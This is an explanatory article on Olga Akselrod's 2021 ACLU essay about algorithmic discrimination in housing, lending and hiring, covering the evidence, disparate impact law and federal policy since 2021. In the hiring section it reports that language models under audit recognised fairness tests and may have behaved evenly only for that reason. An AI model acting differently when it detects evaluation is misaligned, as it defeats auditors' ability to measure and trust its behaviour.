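# Olga Akselrod's 2021 ACLU essay on AI and racial and economic inequality

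## What did Akselrod argue in 2021?

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Deepen Racial and Economic Inequities* is a short essay by Olga Akselrod, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns and litigates for civil rights in the United States. The ACLU published it on 13 July 2021. Akselrod argues that the software landlords, lenders and employers use to choose among applicants perpetuates past discrimination, and that the Biden administration, then six months old, was neglecting the problem. Writing sixteen months before ChatGPT's release, she mostly used "artificial intelligence" (AI) to mean predictive models. Developers train these models on past records, called training data, to find patterns that can be used to score new people on how likely they are to miss the rent, default on a loan or do well in a job.

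Akselrod joined the ACLU in December 2019, after 13 years at the Innocence Project, which works to exonerate the wrongly convicted. She was a senior staff attorney in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program when she wrote the essay. Her ACLU biography now lists her as senior counsel, leading the program's work on algorithmic discrimination in employment and other economic opportunities. In April 2021, before the essay appeared that July, she was one of the contacts on a coalition comment, the *Senate HELP Committee Comment re Training on Hiring Technologies* (2021).

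The occasion for the essay was *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021), a letter that 27 organisations sent the same day to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The signatories complained that the Trump administration's orders and guidance on AI remained in force, and that a new federal task force on AI research had no member whose work had focused on algorithmic bias, civil rights or accountability. Akselrod was one of the letter's two named contacts. Smaller groups of organisations sent federal agencies three memos on hiring, housing and financial services, which contain most of the technical and legal detail behind her essay.

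### The argument in order

Akselrod began with the economic case that promoters make for AI, which is that it will raise productivity and output per person and create jobs. She did not dispute this, but asked, "Whose futures and whose wallets are we talking about?" An economy can grow while already disadvantaged people fall further behind, and the rest of the essay is about how AI could cause this.

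Akselrod argued that people build AI and then deploy it in institutions with a long record of discrimination, such as the criminal legal system, housing, the workplace and finance. Bias can enter through the outcome developers choose for a model to predict, the training data, and the way people design and use the system. She added that the technology industry has too few people who understand these harms and can work to address them.

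Akselrod's claims about housing, lending and hiring varied in strength. She wrote that landlords regularly turn away people who could pay the rent because tenant screening algorithms, which score or vet rental applicants, mark them as ineligible. She also wrote that AI lending tools had overcharged people of colour "by millions". On hiring, she wrote only of "enormous risks", especially for people with disabilities. Her boldest claim was that AI "has worsened" discriminatory practices rather than helping to eliminate them. That is a comparison with the loan officers, landlords and recruiters who made these decisions before, and she gave no figures for either side.

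Akselrod ended the essay by arguing that federal agencies had not made sure AI systems comply with civil rights law, and that the administration had promised racial equity across its policies but had left it out of its technology policy. She concluded that the country's economic and racial divide would deepen unless the agencies acted.

The essay covers less than its title suggests. Akselrod listed education, housing, employment and credit, "to name just a few", but gave no example from education. She did not discuss public benefits, although governments also use software to decide who receives them. She also did not distinguish between models that learn from data and simpler automated checks. A program that rejects any applicant whose name appears in court records does not learn from data, but it can do much of the harm she described.

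### How bias gets in

Akselrod wrote that bias is often "baked into the outcomes the AI is asked to predict". No database records whether someone is a good tenant, for example, so a developer has to have the model predict a recorded event that seems close enough, such as an eviction filing. A filing shows that a landlord went to court, but it is much weaker evidence that the tenant did anything wrong. *Addressing Technology's Role in Housing Discrimination* (2021), the housing memo from the ACLU and six other organisations, explains why. Landlords file about three million eviction cases a year, and few end in a judgment for the landlord at trial. Many are dismissed or end in an agreement that lets the tenant stay and keep paying rent. Other tenants lose by default because they never received notice or could not afford to fight. In Washington, D.C., twenty landlords filed nearly half of all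 eviction cases in 2018, often suing the same tenants repeatedly.

A model that predicts filings would therefore learn, in part, which tenants rent from litigious landlords. The memo's signatories objected to a slightly different practice, landlords rejecting applicants because of an old filing. Filings have the same weakness whether a model uses them as evidence or predicts them.

A sensible target does not help if the training data are bad, and Akselrod mentioned that the data may be discriminatory or unrepresentative. Her essay also mentioned a response that a coalition of advocacy groups had sent to federal financial regulators on 1 July 2021, which gives an example of discriminatory data. The response, *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), posted by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, described how a federal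 agency in the 1930s shaded communities of colour red on its maps and coded them as hazardous. It also cited a 2018 Brookings Institution study, which found that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued 23 percent lower than homes in mostly white ones, after adjusting for the features of the house and nearby amenities.

A model trained on such valuations cannot distinguish a price that is low because the roof is in poor condition from one that is low because of who lives on the street, so it reproduces the discount. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the problem, because the test valuations contain the same discount and the model scores better for matching it.

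Unrepresentative data harm people by leaving them out. Black and Latino Americans are more likely to have no credit record, or one too thin to score. The coalition attributed this partly to these groups' reliance on payday lenders and cheque cashers, which often do not report payments to the credit bureaus. As a result, someone who has repaid every loan on time may still be missing from the data.

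Design choices are the third way bias can enter, and the coalition's example was Upstart, an online lending platform whose models use unconventional data about applicants. Upstart had grouped colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students, so an applicant's loan terms could depend on how well other people at the same college had done on those tests. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected that such education data posed a high risk to borrowers of colour. Upstart dropped the test-score grouping, adjusted how its models treat colleges that mainly serve minority students, and accepted an independent monitor. The problem was the decision to use the test scores, even though they may have been accurate and loan repayment is a reasonable thing to predict.

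Bias can also develop after a system launches. The coalition gave the example of a credit advertisement that pictures a man. The delivery system shows it to somewhat more men than women. More men click because more men have seen it, but the system treats the clicks as a sign of male interest and shifts delivery further towards men. After enough rounds, few women learn of the offer.

Akselrod's remark about who works in the industry concerns whether anyone notices the bias. She offered no evidence for it in the essay. The coalition did have an anecdote about Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist who discovered that facial recognition software worked well for her white friends but not for her. That story supports hiring people from more varied backgrounds, which is related to, but not quite the same as, Akselrod's point about people who understand the harms.

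### Proxies

Akselrod's housing example depends on the idea of a proxy, though she never used the word. A proxy for race is data that tracks race closely enough to stand in for it. She wrote that tenant screening algorithms use eviction and criminal histories, which reflect long-standing racial disparities. A landlord who screens on these histories will turn away Black applicants more often, even if the database doesn't record race and the landlord doesn't know any applicant's race.

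The seven organisations behind the housing memo also signed a memo on financial services, *Addressing Technology's Role in Financial Services Discrimination* (2021). They wrote that online searches, social media history and the college a person attended "can easily become proxies for protected characteristics". They did not want lenders to give up on new data altogether. Conventional credit scores already show large racial gaps, and the signatories thought that records of bank deposits and withdrawals held promise for people whom those scores shut out.

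How closely a variable stands in for race matters in law. The Lawyers' Committee's coalition treated postcode (zip code) and language preference as close proxies, which lenders may not use in a credit model any more than race itself. Under the coalition's test, a lender is in effect using race if a variable predicts default solely or largely because it is correlated with race.

Regulators also use the word "proxy" in an almost opposite sense, to mean an estimate of race that helps them check for discrimination. To find out whether a lender's model harms Black applicants, an examiner needs to know which applicants are Black, but lenders often have no record of this, so the examiner estimates it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the racial breakdown of people with the applicant's surname in census data, then adjusts for the racial make-up of the area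 where the applicant lives. The result is a probability for each racial group. The examiner can use an applicant's address this way even though the lender may not use it as a stand-in for race when scoring borrowers. The ACLU and its partners wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, to improve the method.

### The legal test, applied to an invented case

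None of the routes Akselrod described requires anyone to intend harm, so her argument relies heavily on disparate impact law. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever anyone intended. Disparate treatment, the other branch of discrimination law, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. The Lawyers' Committee's coalition summarised the usual test for disparate impact in three parts. A policy that disproportionately harms a protected group is unlawful if it does not advance a legitimate interest, or if there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a policy that serves the same interest with less harm to the group.

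For now, the law firmly supports this test in housing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its own regulation on how such claims work and leave the matter to the courts, as HUD (2026) explained in the Federal Register. In August 2026 HUD was still describing the deletion as a proposal. The law on lending is less settled. The 2021 papers quoted a test from Regulation B, the CFPB's rule on equal access to credit. The bureau has since eliminated or narrowed three of that regulation's protections, so those papers are no longer a safe guide to lending law. Two organisations sued over the changes in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

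In an invented example, a large landlord receives applications from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white renters. In each group, 90 percent would pay the rent. About their records, 30 percent of the Black applicants and 10 percent of the white applicants have eviction filings, but within each group, applicants with a filing are as likely to pay as those without one. The landlord rejects everyone with a filing.

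| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would pay the rent | 900 | 900 |
| Have an eviction filing, so the landlord rejects them | 300 | 100 |
| Would have paid, among those with a filing | 270 | 90 |
| Get a home | 700 | 900 |

This rule uses only whether a filing exists, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same record get the same answer. A claim of disparate treatment would therefore probably fail, unless the applicants could show that the landlord chose the rule because it would keep out Black applicants. Filings are also a fairly loose proxy for race here. Although three quarters of the people with a filing are Black, 70 percent of the Black applicants do not have one.

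Disparate impact is the better claim. The landlord rejects 30 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants, so Black applicants are rejected at three times the rate. They are accepted at 78 percent of the white rate (70 percent against 90 percent), just under the four fifths that federal hiring guidelines from 1978 used as a rule of thumb for spotting a problem. Housing law has no fixed threshold. A gap alone is not enough. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the Supreme Court attached "safeguards" against abusive claims to its 2015 decision. One of them is that the applicants must point to a policy that causes the gap. Here they can point to the landlord's rule, because without it the two groups would have the same acceptance rate.

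The landlord then has to justify the rule. Collecting rent is clearly a legitimate interest, so the dispute is over whether the rule serves it. Before screening, 200 of the 2,000 applicants, or 10 percent, would fail to pay. After screening, 160 of the 1,600 accepted applicants would fail to pay, which is still 10 percent. The rule turns away 360 people who would have paid and works no better than rejecting 400 applicants at random. On these facts the justification fails and the applicants win.

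These invented facts favor the applicants, though. Some landlords do file because a tenant has stopped paying, and a real defendant would look for data showing that filings predict missed rent. If the numbers are changed so that 80 percent of people with a filing would pay, against 92 percent of people without one, the rule cuts the share of non-payers from 10.4 percent to 8 percent. It also rejects 320 people who would have paid, 240 of them Black. That reduction gives the landlord an argument, but whether it is enough depends on how strictly a court reads the requirement. The ACLU and its partners wanted HUD to say that screening on eviction records must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to the landlord's purpose. A blanket ban on anyone with a filing would be hard to justify under that standard.

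If the landlord gets past that point, the case depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In many courts, the applicants must then identify one. With the original numbers this is easy, because ignoring filings keeps the share of non-payers at 10 percent and eliminates the racial gap. With the revised numbers, they would have to find a rule that protects the landlord's income about as well. They might propose counting only cases that the landlord won at trial, a limit some jurisdictions had already adopted by 2021, or looking at the applicant's own record of paying rent. Each proposal needs supporting data, which the landlord or the screening company usually has. It may also be unclear whom to sue. According to The Leadership Conference's *AI + Tenant Screening*, screening companies have argued that the Fair Housing Act does not cover them because they are not housing providers,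 while housing advocates reply that the companies act as the landlord's agents.

A lender or landlord that uses a trained model can try more alternatives than one that applies a single fixed rule. The Lawyers' Committee's coalition described several. A developer can move the cut-off score slightly, which has little downside if many applicants of colour score just below it. The developer can also replace a variable that drives much of the disparity, or train a different kind of model on the same data, and compare the versions for accuracy and racial gaps. Someone still has to choose between the versions, and has to know or estimate the applicants' race to see the gaps.

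## Does the evidence support the essay's claims?

A gap between groups can be evidence that an AI tool discriminates, but testing Akselrod's claim that AI "has worsened" discrimination also requires a comparison with the decisions people make without it. Researchers have made that comparison for mortgages and, more loosely, for hiring, but the main evidence on tenant screening doesn't include it.

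### Housing

Akselrod described the court records and other data behind tenant screening as "notoriously full of errors", and serious errors certainly happen. The Leadership Conference reports that researchers found hundreds of federal lawsuits over software that had matched an applicant to someone else's criminal record, eviction case or debts. In the housing memo, the ACLU and its partners listed practices that lead to such mistakes, including searching court records by name alone and reporting cases without their outcomes. The lawsuits can't be used to calculate an error rate, though, because they leave out accurate reports and applicants who never learned why a landlord rejected them.

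The memo's figures on eviction filings show that accurate records can also mislead. Few of the three million cases a year end in a judgment for the landlord at trial, but that does not mean most of the tenants had paid their rent. Some of those who lose by default presumably owe money.

The memo also cites research showing that landlords evict Black tenants, especially Black women, at disproportionate rates. It notes that HUD acknowledged in 2016 that screening for criminal records tends to have a disparate impact on Black and Latino renters.

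*A Home for Digital Equity* (Humber, 2023) describes the case of Mikhail Arroyo, whose mother applied for him to move into her Connecticut apartment after an accident left him severely disabled. A program called CrimSafe showed the leasing agent only the words "Records Found". The record was a 2014 retail theft charge that had been dismissed. Arroyo spent another year in a nursing home. A federal court later ruled for the screening company, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, because landlords set the program's criteria and made the final decisions.

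The same company, by then called SafeRent Solutions, faced a stronger challenge in Massachusetts. In May 2022, ten months after Akselrod's essay, two Black renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, and a community organisation sued it. Both women used government housing vouchers to pay part of their rent. Landlords had rejected them because of their SafeRent scores, which the company's software calculated partly from credit history.

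According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, the score counted debts unrelated to renting but ignored housing vouchers. On average, housing authorities pay more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The firm also cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. If the allegations were right, the score gave weight to a measure with a large racial gap and left out one of the best reasons to expect the rent to be paid. Louis had a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years, but landlords could not adjust the score to reflect it.

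ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that SafeRent argued it should not be liable because it left the decision to the landlord. In January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of the law in someone else's case. They argued that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies and set out what plaintiffs must allege to bring a disparate impact claim. They did not offer evidence that SafeRent's scores were discriminatory.

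In July 2023 the judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to proceed. She found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score and that it had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters. SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and the judge gave final approval in November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that for five years, landlords must certify that an applicant does not hold a voucher before they can get a SafeRent score. The court never ruled on whether the scores were discriminatory.

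These cases make it plausible that screening software shuts out people who could pay, as Akselrod wrote, but they don't show what landlords would have done without it. A landlord who called Louis's previous landlord might have accepted her. But a landlord using personal judgement can also reject an applicant for being Black, and leaves no score to examine afterwards. Neither the memo nor the lawsuit measured which happens more often, so the claim that AI has worsened housing discrimination remains unproven.

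### Lending

Akselrod gave no source for her claim that borrowers of colour had overpaid "by millions thanks to AI tools used by lenders", and the financial services memo from the ACLU and its partners doesn't give one either.

The likely source is a study by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, published in final form as *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). Earlier versions had received wide press coverage. One news story was headlined *Disparity in home lending costs minorities millions, researchers find*, which is close to Akselrod's wording, though nothing in her text confirms the connection.

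A borrower may pay more because of race or because the loan is riskier, and any study of lending has to separate the two. Bartlett and colleagues did this by using mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. These companies protect the lender against default in return for a fee, which depends on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The lender therefore bears no credit risk, and the fee is the same for two loans with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. If Black and Latino borrowers still pay higher rates than other borrowers with the same score and ratio, credit risk cannot be the reason.

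The researchers called the remaining gap discrimination because, as they read US lending law, only creditworthiness can justify such a gap. By that definition, a lender that never considers race still discriminates if it charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around and those people are disproportionately Black or Latino.

The results changed between versions. American Banker's *Weren't algorithms supposed to make digital mortgages colorblind?* and Inman's *Online mortgage lenders aren't ending discrimination* (2018) covered an early version. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019) summarises the 2019 working paper. Interest gaps are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

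| Version | Extra interest paid by Black and Latino borrowers | Yearly cost, all lenders | Algorithmic lenders compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 to 9 basis points | Up to $500 million | Same gap |
| 2019 | 7.9 on purchase loans, 3.6 on refinancing | $765 million | Gap about 40 percent smaller than at face-to-face lenders; no gap in approvals |
| 2022 | Significantly higher rates | Over $450 million | Similar gap on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans; smaller on some government-insured loans |

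On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points comes to about $237 in the first year. The totals are large because millions of households have mortgages. Those totals cover every kind of lender, including those whose loan officers met borrowers in person. Akselrod's "millions" could still be right for the algorithmic lenders alone, since even 2% of the published total would be $9 million a year.

The phrase "thanks to AI tools" implies that borrowers would have paid less without them, but the 2019 version, the most recent of the three when Akselrod wrote, suggests the opposite. Black and Latino borrowers paid 5.3 basis points extra on purchase loans from algorithmic lenders, compared with 7.9 across all lenders. In-person lenders also rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. Lenders lose money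 when they turn away a borrower whose loan is guaranteed, so the researchers attributed those rejections to human bias. They estimated that this bias led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants from 2009 to 2015.

The published version is less favourable to algorithms because the price advantage disappears on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. It remains on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration between 2009 and 2015, and on refinancing loans the agency insured in 2018 and 2019. But none of the three versions reports a wider gap at algorithmic lenders than at other lenders. If this was Akselrod's source, it supports her claim that lenders using algorithms can discriminate but undercuts her claim that AI has made things worse.

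The comparison has its own weaknesses. Borrowers choose where to apply, and those who apply online may compare more offers, which would narrow the gap whatever the software did. The researchers also said it was unclear how the overcharging happened, so they had not shown that a trained model set the higher prices.

Other researchers have disputed the size of the gap. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021) reported a study by Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The study found little or no racial gap in loan terms at online lenders after adjusting for loan size and the factors that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac price. Adjusting for loan size matters because a lender has to recover its fixed costs from a smaller balance on a small loan. Whether this is fair depends partly on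 whether the law allows lenders to pass on costs unrelated to creditworthiness.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, reached a much harsher conclusion about approvals a month after Akselrod's essay. Holding 17 factors constant in 2019 mortgage applications, its reporters found that lenders were 40 to 80 percent more likely to reject applicants of colour than white applicants. The Markup blamed mortgage-approval algorithms in its title, but the figure describes lenders' decisions as a whole and can't separate the software's contribution from that of the staff.

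A later audit came closer to isolating the software's effect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by an online platform that approved and priced every loan automatically, and compared the lender's returns across groups. If the model estimated risk correctly, interest should have offset expected defaults, making each group's loans about equally profitable. A group whose loans earned unusually high returns had probably paid too much for its level of risk.

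Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. The model had underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, so women were the ones overpaying. Coots and colleagues could correct both errors by including race and gender in the model, but lenders are not allowed to do that.

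This result counts against a blanket claim that lending software overcharges Black borrowers, but it comes from one platform and covers the pricing of loans people received, not rejections. The lender favoured Black borrowers relative to their risk, but still aimed for higher returns on them on average because it rated them as riskier. This kind of test takes a borrower's risk of default as given, so it cannot address the objection that past discrimination helped create that risk.

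The word "worsened" has some support if AI is compared with older software instead of people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2022 study of credit markets by Fuster and other economists, which showed that machine learning can predict more accurately and still widen disparities between racial groups. Some groups benefit disproportionately from the better predictions.

Twelve days before Akselrod's essay appeared, the Mortgage Bankers Association argued that AI could reach people whom conventional scoring misses. It was responding to the same federal request for information as the civil rights coalition. It cited estimates that 26 million Americans had no credit record and that conventional models could not score another 19 million. It also cited a CFPB report on one lender whose use of AI and alternative data produced 27 percent more approvals than conventional scoring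 would have, at average borrowing costs 16 percent lower.

The association accepted part of the critics' argument, writing that AI reduces the likelihood of face-to-face discrimination but can introduce bias in other ways, including through factors shaped by historical racism. It wanted regulators to say how large a disparity had to be before a lender must act. Quicken Loans was less forthcoming about the Berkeley study. It replied that its Rocket Mortgage calculations did not use race, which addresses disparate treatment but not the disparate impact the researchers described.

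Some enforcement cases also cover decisions by both people and software. In July 2025 a student lender agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025). The allegations included disparate impact from AI underwriting, "arbitrary human-based loan assessments" and a rule that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status.

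### Hiring

Akselrod's warning of "enormous risks" in hiring was about what could happen. Several recent audits have measured bias directly, but in a newer technology, the general-purpose language models behind chatbots. The audits give these models job applications that are identical except for a name associated with a particular race or gender.

The method comes from field experiments on human recruiters, so a rough comparison is possible. In the most recent large experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Applicants with distinctively white names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

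Gao and colleagues copied that design with 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the group, favoured white names by 2.12 points, more than the human recruiters did. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest margin was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model from 2024. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

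This is the best evidence that a language model can be worse than human recruiters, and that the problem did not last in that form, although a model that favours Black applicants also discriminates. But the evidence that a model can be worse comes from a single early model, and a gap in percentage points is hard to compare when recruiters and models call back different shares of applicants.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found less bias in a set of mostly newer models. The researchers sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates against each other. None of the 36 racial and gender comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction. The difference in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from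 zero. On the ranking task, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked, usually described the exercise as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, which the models identified as bias tests without being asked only 2 percent of the time. For hiring, the results ruled out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier research, but the lending and triage data were not precise enough to do so.

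In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no gap in approvals between Black and white names, although racial associations remained inside the models. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race outright and found a worse result. With full financial details, four of the five models tested produced larger racial gaps in interest rates than an earlier study had found among comparable borrowers in the real market. A lender should not tell a model the applicant's race, so this result is better read as a warning about what the models will do with that information.

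Changing only the name on an application also leaves out much of what worried Akselrod. It tests for disparate treatment, but both versions list the same college, address and gaps in employment. A model that marks people down for any of these can pass the test and still reject more Black applicants in a real pool where such details differ by race. Finding that kind of disparate impact requires data on real applicants. Employers and software companies hold that data, and lawsuits such as the one against Workday, a maker of hiring software, may bring it out.

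Neither hiring audit tested for bias against people with disabilities, the group Akselrod named first. An applicant's name does not reveal a speech impairment or the use of a screen reader, and an audit of written applications cannot show how a video interview tool would score that applicant.

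## What were federal agencies asked to do, and what happened?

The coalition letter of 13 July 2021 went to Eric Lander, Lynne Parker and Alondra Nelson, three White House officials responsible for science and AI policy. On his first day in office, President Biden had told federal agencies to look for policies that held back people of colour and other underserved groups. The signatories complained that the Office of Science and Technology Policy had not carried that commitment into its AI priorities. Yu, Rieke and Duarte published the letter in *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology’s Role in Discrimination* for Upturn, a research group that works on technology and civil rights.

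The signatories asked the office to help other agencies find out where government policy on AI, including inaction, was creating racial barriers. They also wanted civil rights groups and affected communities to have seats on advisory bodies, and federal funding for research on preventing discrimination. The letter's contacts were Akselrod and Harlan Yu, Upturn's executive director. Yu's colleagues Aaron Rieke and Natasha Duarte were the contacts for the three attached memos, so the detailed proposals should not be attributed to Akselrod alone. The coalition noted that not every signatory had endorsed every recommendation, and only eight organisations signed the hiring memo.

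### The demands

In the ACLU's *Addressing Technology’s Role in Hiring Discrimination* (2021), the eight organisations began by noting that rejected applicants rarely complain because they rarely know what software assessed them. By January 2021 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology.

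The signatories wanted the EEOC to stop waiting for complaints. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, allows the agency to conduct technical studies and publish the results. The signatories wrote that the agency had never used this power to find out which hiring tools employers were adopting. An EEOC commissioner can also start an investigation by filing a formal accusation, called a charge, even if no applicant has complained.

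Another request went to the Labor Department office that audited several thousand federal contractors a year. A 1965 executive order required those contractors to ensure equal opportunity, but the audit paperwork included no questions about the technology they used to select applicants.

The memo's most ambitious demand was an update of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has a disparate impact must validate it, usually with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The guidelines do not cover disability or age. The signatories also feared that an employer could validate a test on correlation alone. For example, a model might show that a firm's best salespeople happened to live near the office. That correlation could be real even if living nearby had nothing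 to do with selling, and distance from the office may correlate with race.

For housing, the ACLU and its partners relied mainly on the Fair Housing Act. HUD had advised landlords in 2016 that they need reliable evidence that rejecting people with criminal records protects safety or property. In their memo, the groups asked for similar guidance on eviction records and credit reports. They also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study tenant screening companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order a company to answer written questions about its business. Outsiders can otherwise learn little about how a screening company matches a name to a court record or calculates a score. The groups also asked HUD to tell advertising platforms that they can break the law if their delivery algorithms steer housing ads away from protected groups, even when the advertiser targeted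 everyone in an area.

The finance memo's central idea was to use a system banks already had. Federal supervisors expect banks to control "model risk", which they had defined as the harm a bad model does to the bank, such as financial loss or damage to its reputation. The ACLU and its partners wanted the definition to include discriminatory outcomes for customers. A bank would then have to document and independently review a model's racial effects, much as it checks the model's accuracy.

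The legal basis was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as interpreted in Regulation B at the time. The signatories wanted regulators to test for less discriminatory alternatives themselves. They also asked for clearer standards for special purpose credit programs, in which lenders may legally consider race or sex to reach people shut out of the credit market.

In the 1 July 2021 comment that the Lawyers' Committee posted, 44 organisations including the ACLU had already asked five financial regulators to redefine model risk in this way. They proposed that a lender adopt a less discriminatory model if any loss of performance stayed within the margin the lender already tolerated for other purposes.

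### Results from 2021 to 2024

The EEOC acted first. On 28 October 2021 its chair, Charlotte Burrows, the addressee of the coalition's hiring memo, launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness. The EEOC (2021) planned to set up an internal working group, hold listening sessions, identify promising practices, issue new guidance and gather information about the "adoption, design, and impact" of hiring technologies. The quoted phrase also appears word for word in the memo. Someone at the agency had probably read the memo, and it may have influenced the plan's wording, but there is no evidence that it caused the initiative. The EEOC traced its interest in the subject to a public meeting in 2016, had already trained investigators on AI in 2021, and did not mention the letter or the memo.

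In May 2022 the EEOC published guidance on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. For example, an employer may have to offer a disabled applicant another way to take an automated test. In May 2023 the agency published guidance on checking AI tools for disparate impact under Title VII, and warned employers that they may be responsible for tools they buy from vendors. Both documents explained existing law and created no new duties. The second applied the 1978 guidelines to AI, but the update the signatories wanted did not happen.

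There was less enforcement. The EEOC's best-known case was against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in August 2023. The case began when an applicant complained after reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview, so it was not the kind of investigation the signatories had in mind. It also involved an explicit age limit, which is much easier to prove than bias in a trained model. Civil rights groups pressed the EEOC again in a follow-up letter in January 2024.

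The Labor Department came closer to what the signatories wanted. In August 2023 it revised its standard audit letter to ask contractors for information about any AI or algorithms they used to recruit, screen and hire.

Lander and Nelson, at the White House, called for an AI "bill of rights" in October 2021, three months after receiving the letter. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* a year later. One of its five principles was protection from algorithmic discrimination, which addressed the complaint that the office had neglected the subject, but the Blueprint was not binding. The coalition also made some progress on advisory bodies when the government appointed the head of Data & Society, one of the letter's signatories, to the National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022.

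In February 2023, the FTC and CFPB invited public comments about tenant screening, but the FTC did not order screening companies to answer questions. In October 2023, the two agencies obtained $15 million from TransUnion over failings that included inaccurate eviction records. The Justice Department settled a case over Meta's housing advertisements in June 2022, and Meta agreed to reduce racial differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it.

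HUD published guidance on tenant screening and on digital advertising in the spring of 2024. The guidance covered eviction, credit and criminal records, much as the memo had asked. The immediate cause was Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, not the letter. The order had given HUD 180 days to write guidance on these subjects.

Financial regulators did the least on the main demand, which was to redefine model risk. They had not done so by the end of 2024. Their closest step was a joint rule, issued that year, on software that estimates home values. It requires mortgage lenders that use such software to have quality controls designed to ensure compliance with anti-discrimination law. The rule addresses the undervaluation of homes in Black neighbourhoods, but not models that decide who gets a loan.

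### The reversal

Much of this depended on executive orders and guidance, which a new president can withdraw without Congress. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and then the 1965 order on federal contractors, the basis for most of the Labor Department audits. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website the same month. On 23 April Trump signed an order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate disparate impact from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

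The EEOC stopped investigating disparate impact. One reason it gave was that other forms of discrimination were "more egregious", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

In February 2026 the EEOC's new chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not. Its reasoning is in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

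The office began from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. The office argued that holding employers liable for effects alone creates that pressure, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. An employer that could lose a lawsuit over the resulting gap has a reason to close it by considering race.

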